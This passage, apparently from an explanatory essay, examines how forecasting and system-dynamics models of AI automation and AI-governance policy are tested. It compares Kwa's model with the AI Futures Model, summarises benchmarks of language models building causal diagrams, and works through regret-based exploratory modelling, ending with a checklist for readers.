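Kwa's model is also a structural test of the AI Futures Model, because it leaves out research taste, full automation and several other features. Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification, but he made about seven changes at once. Most of them delay automation, while his formula for combining labour and computing power brings it forward, so the two models might agree partly because the changes cancel out. Testing every combination of seven changes would take 128 versions, few enough to run them all.

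The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks because the models have so much in common. They use the same equation for diminishing returns and similar S-curves for automation. Kwa based his schedule for computing power after 2030 on the AI Futures Model's, and his parameter ranges partly on other forecasting models. Averaging the forecasts of two equally good models would reduce the typical error by 29 percent if their errors were independent, but by only 5 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.8.

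Kwa has a better argument than the agreement between models alone. He chose most of his assumptions to make automation come later, and his model still predicted it within a decade. This suggests that early dates don't depend on the features he removed, but it doesn't test the assumptions the models share, such as the continued growth of computing power. A developer of the AI Futures Model thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99 percent automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than the model's output implied.

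### Asking a different kind of model

The most demanding test is to ask the same question in another kind of model. In the three-lab example, the model of an average lab passed calibration but failed this test. It gave the same risk under a minimum standard as under a subsidy, but in the version with separate labs the subsidy was nearly useless.

The equivalent for the AI Futures Model would be to give each company its own copy of the equations and a rule for responding to rivals. This might hardly change the forecast date, since the leading company would still face the same technical obstacles, but it could greatly change the effect of a pause, because companies could hide their progress or refuse to join.

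If two kinds of model disagree, the modeller has to find the assumption responsible. Giving every simulated lab the same safety effort should make the model that simulates labs separately match the one that uses an average lab. If the results still differ, at least one of the programs probably contains a mistake. If they match, the original disagreement comes from differences between labs, and the modeller can look for evidence about how large those are.

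### Letting AI systems build the alternatives

Modellers rarely test many structures because building each one takes time. AI systems could speed this up. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on turning written descriptions into causal diagrams, which show what affects what but can't be simulated. Some descriptions used nonsense words so that the language models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In other tests, the language models had to produce diagrams of road rage or the American Revolution with a given number of variables or loops.

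The best language model passed 92.9 percent of the tests. GPT-4o found every link in the nonsense descriptions but often got the direction of an effect wrong when the text said that less of one thing meant less of another. When the language models failed to follow instructions about size and content, they most often included too few feedback loops. In a model of AI governance, a missing loop could be the one through which accidents lead to regulation.

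Later tests also covered models that a computer can run. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) reports results for seven language models from Google and Anthropic. The table gives the highest score for each task, and these scores come from different language models.

| Task | Number of tests | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Draw causal diagrams | 53 | 88.7% |
| Include the causes that experts consider essential (diagrams only) | 3 | 33.3% |
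| Build stock-and-flow models | 46 | 63.0% |
| Correct errors in a stock-and-flow model | 7 | 42.9% |
| Discuss an existing model | 17 | 94.1% |
| Find and explain errors in discussion | 7 | 100% |

Language models were much better at explaining an error than at correcting it, so Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest feeding the explanations back to the AI that builds the model. Some of these scores rest on very few tests. For example, three successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 10 to 82 percent.

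*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) reports that the best language model running on a local computer scored 77 percent on the causal diagrams, compared with 89 percent for the best cloud model. The local model passed only one of the eight tests that involved adding to an existing diagram without changing the rest. That is a serious weakness for structural testing, where a modeller wants to change one part and keep everything else fixed.

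In *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), twelve AI agents built models of the climate cycle behind El Niño from 35 years of observations. Six scored higher than a published model, and the best, which used Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.515 against the published model's 0.378. The agents tried different structures, as a modeller of AI risk would want them to. Climate modellers can use observations to judge which structure is better. An AI system could produce a hundred plausible race models in a day, but the modeller would have no comparable record of AI catastrophes to help decide which to believe.

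Forrester and Peter Senge published a guide to testing system-dynamics models in 1980. As Schoenberg and colleagues point out, an AI tool that builds a model doesn't necessarily run any of these tests. A hundred models built by one language model also wouldn't be independent, since they might all leave out the same feedback loop.

### Exploratory modelling

If testing leaves many sets of assumptions standing, a modeller can turn to exploratory modelling, which has four steps:

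1. Choose a range for each uncertain input and draw combinations of values. Each combination is one possible future. With three values for each of Kwa's 8 parameters, there are 6,561 combinations, and a program can run them all. The AI Futures Model's 33 parameters would give 5.6 quadrillion, so the modeller has to take a sample.
2. Run every policy in every sampled future.
3. Decide what counts as failure, such as a risk above 35 percent, and look for what the failed runs have in common. A pause might fail mostly in futures where an outsider is less than ten months behind and safety research is slow.
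4. Compare the policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy for that future.

In this invented example, a government chooses between a two-year pause and binding safety standards without a pause. The first two columns of numbers give the chance of catastrophe, and the last two give regret in percentage points.

| Future | Pause | Standards | Regret: pause | Regret: standards |
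|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research is fast | 10% | 30% | 0 | 20 |
| Safety research is slow | 28% | 25% | 3 | 0 |
| An outsider overtakes during the pause | 45% | 35% | 10 | 0 |
| Highest value | 45% | 35% | 10 | 20 |

The pause has the smaller maximum regret, 10 points against 20, because if safety research is fast, it reduces risk much more than the standards do. The standards do better in the other two futures, and their worst outcome is less bad. A government that cared only about the worst outcome would therefore choose the standards.

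The table also shows how to improve the pause. Suppose the pause ends early if an outsider comes within six months of the leader, and that this changes the risks in the three futures to 12, 26 and 36 percent. Its regret is then at most 2 points. This works only if the government can see the outsider's progress in time, which is doubtful when companies and countries have reasons to hide it.

### Applying it to AI governance

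In 2023, Max Reddel, an AI governance specialist, proposed applying these methods to his field. Developers, regulators and the public would be agents, and the modeller would sort the inputs and outputs using the XLRM scheme. An algorithm would first search for futures with especially bad outcomes, then for policies that do well in them. It would keep every policy that no other policy beats on all measures at once, such as safety and economic growth. The modeller would then test those policies in tens of thousands of other futures and show decision-makers the trade-offs between them.

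Reddel sketched how this might work for existential risk but didn't build the model. Nobody appears to have published a full study of this kind since. In 2026, someone proposing a consultancy to do such work for think tanks knew of no one else doing it. Computing time may be one reason. Testing 20 policies in 1,000 futures, with 40 random seeds each, takes 800,000 runs. At a minute per run, that would take one processor about a year and a half, although a modeller could split the runs among many processors. Reddel also warns that decision-makers may find the results hard to absorb.

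Reddel argues that calculating expected outcomes is useless when nobody knows the probabilities, and that exploring many futures avoids the problem. But the modeller still has to judge which futures to include. If the government in the example excluded fast safety research as unrealistic, the pause would have a maximum regret of 10 and the standards would have none, so the recommendation would reverse.

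The width of each range also affects the share of futures in which a policy fails, so that share is not the probability that the policy will fail. Suppose the modeller samples the outsider's delay evenly between 6 and 24 months. The delay is then below 12 months in a third of futures. If the range extends to 42 months, it is below 12 months in only a sixth, and a pause that fails when the delay is that short will seem twice as safe.

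The method is still useful despite this objection, because the modeller can report how much an assumption has to change before another policy becomes better. Readers can then judge whether a change that large is plausible. This is usually easier to discuss than a single probability of catastrophe, because people can argue about one assumption at a time.

### Output or explicit assumptions

Modellers disagree about what a simulation is for. Some treat the output as the main product, while others, like WillPetillo and colleagues, mainly value the causal assumptions that a model makes explicit. Metcalf and Schoenberg argue that using AI responsibly on society's problems requires the AI to build explicit simulation models, because people can inspect a model to find out why it ranks one option above the others.

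Critics of system dynamics object that precise numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled. WillPetillo and colleagues reply that building their model made them uncomfortable with assumptions they had never examined, because they had to state those assumptions precisely enough to calculate with. They say they also became aware of more things they didn't know.

That is a good answer for the people who build a model, but readers don't go through the same process and may see only a graph or a date. The title of Kwa's METR note includes his model's prediction of 99 percent automation in about 2032, and many more people will remember that title than his caveat that he puts little weight on the model's exact dates.

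A model valued for its explicit assumptions still needs testing if its authors draw policy conclusions from it. WillPetillo and colleagues' case for transparency laws, for example, is a claim about how large effects are as well as how they are connected. If one of the steps from harm to regulation takes ten years and the others take weeks, a law that shortens only the quick steps will achieve little. A sensitivity analysis could show how much the outcome depends on each step.

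But leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. Someone who says that a pause would give safety research more time also assumes that the research is fast enough to matter. Writing the argument as an equation makes the assumed speed explicit, so a critic can question it.

### A checklist for readers

- Identify the pathway to catastrophe, and check that developers and governments in the model can respond to the policy.
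- Separate the inputs from the results. A level of risk that the authors chose as a target is an input.
- Check that the equations, values and code are public and agree with one another.
- Try an extreme case by hand, such as no safety research or no human researchers.
- Look for the assumption that would reverse the recommendation, and see whether the authors varied it under each policy.
- See whether they tried other equations or another kind of model. If they cite a second model in support, check how many assumptions it shares with the first.
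- If they compare policies across many futures, find out who chose the ranges and whether slightly wider ones would change the winner.
- Compare the precision of the headline with the spread of results. A risk of "5.8 percent" means little if reasonable assumptions give anything from 4 to 30.
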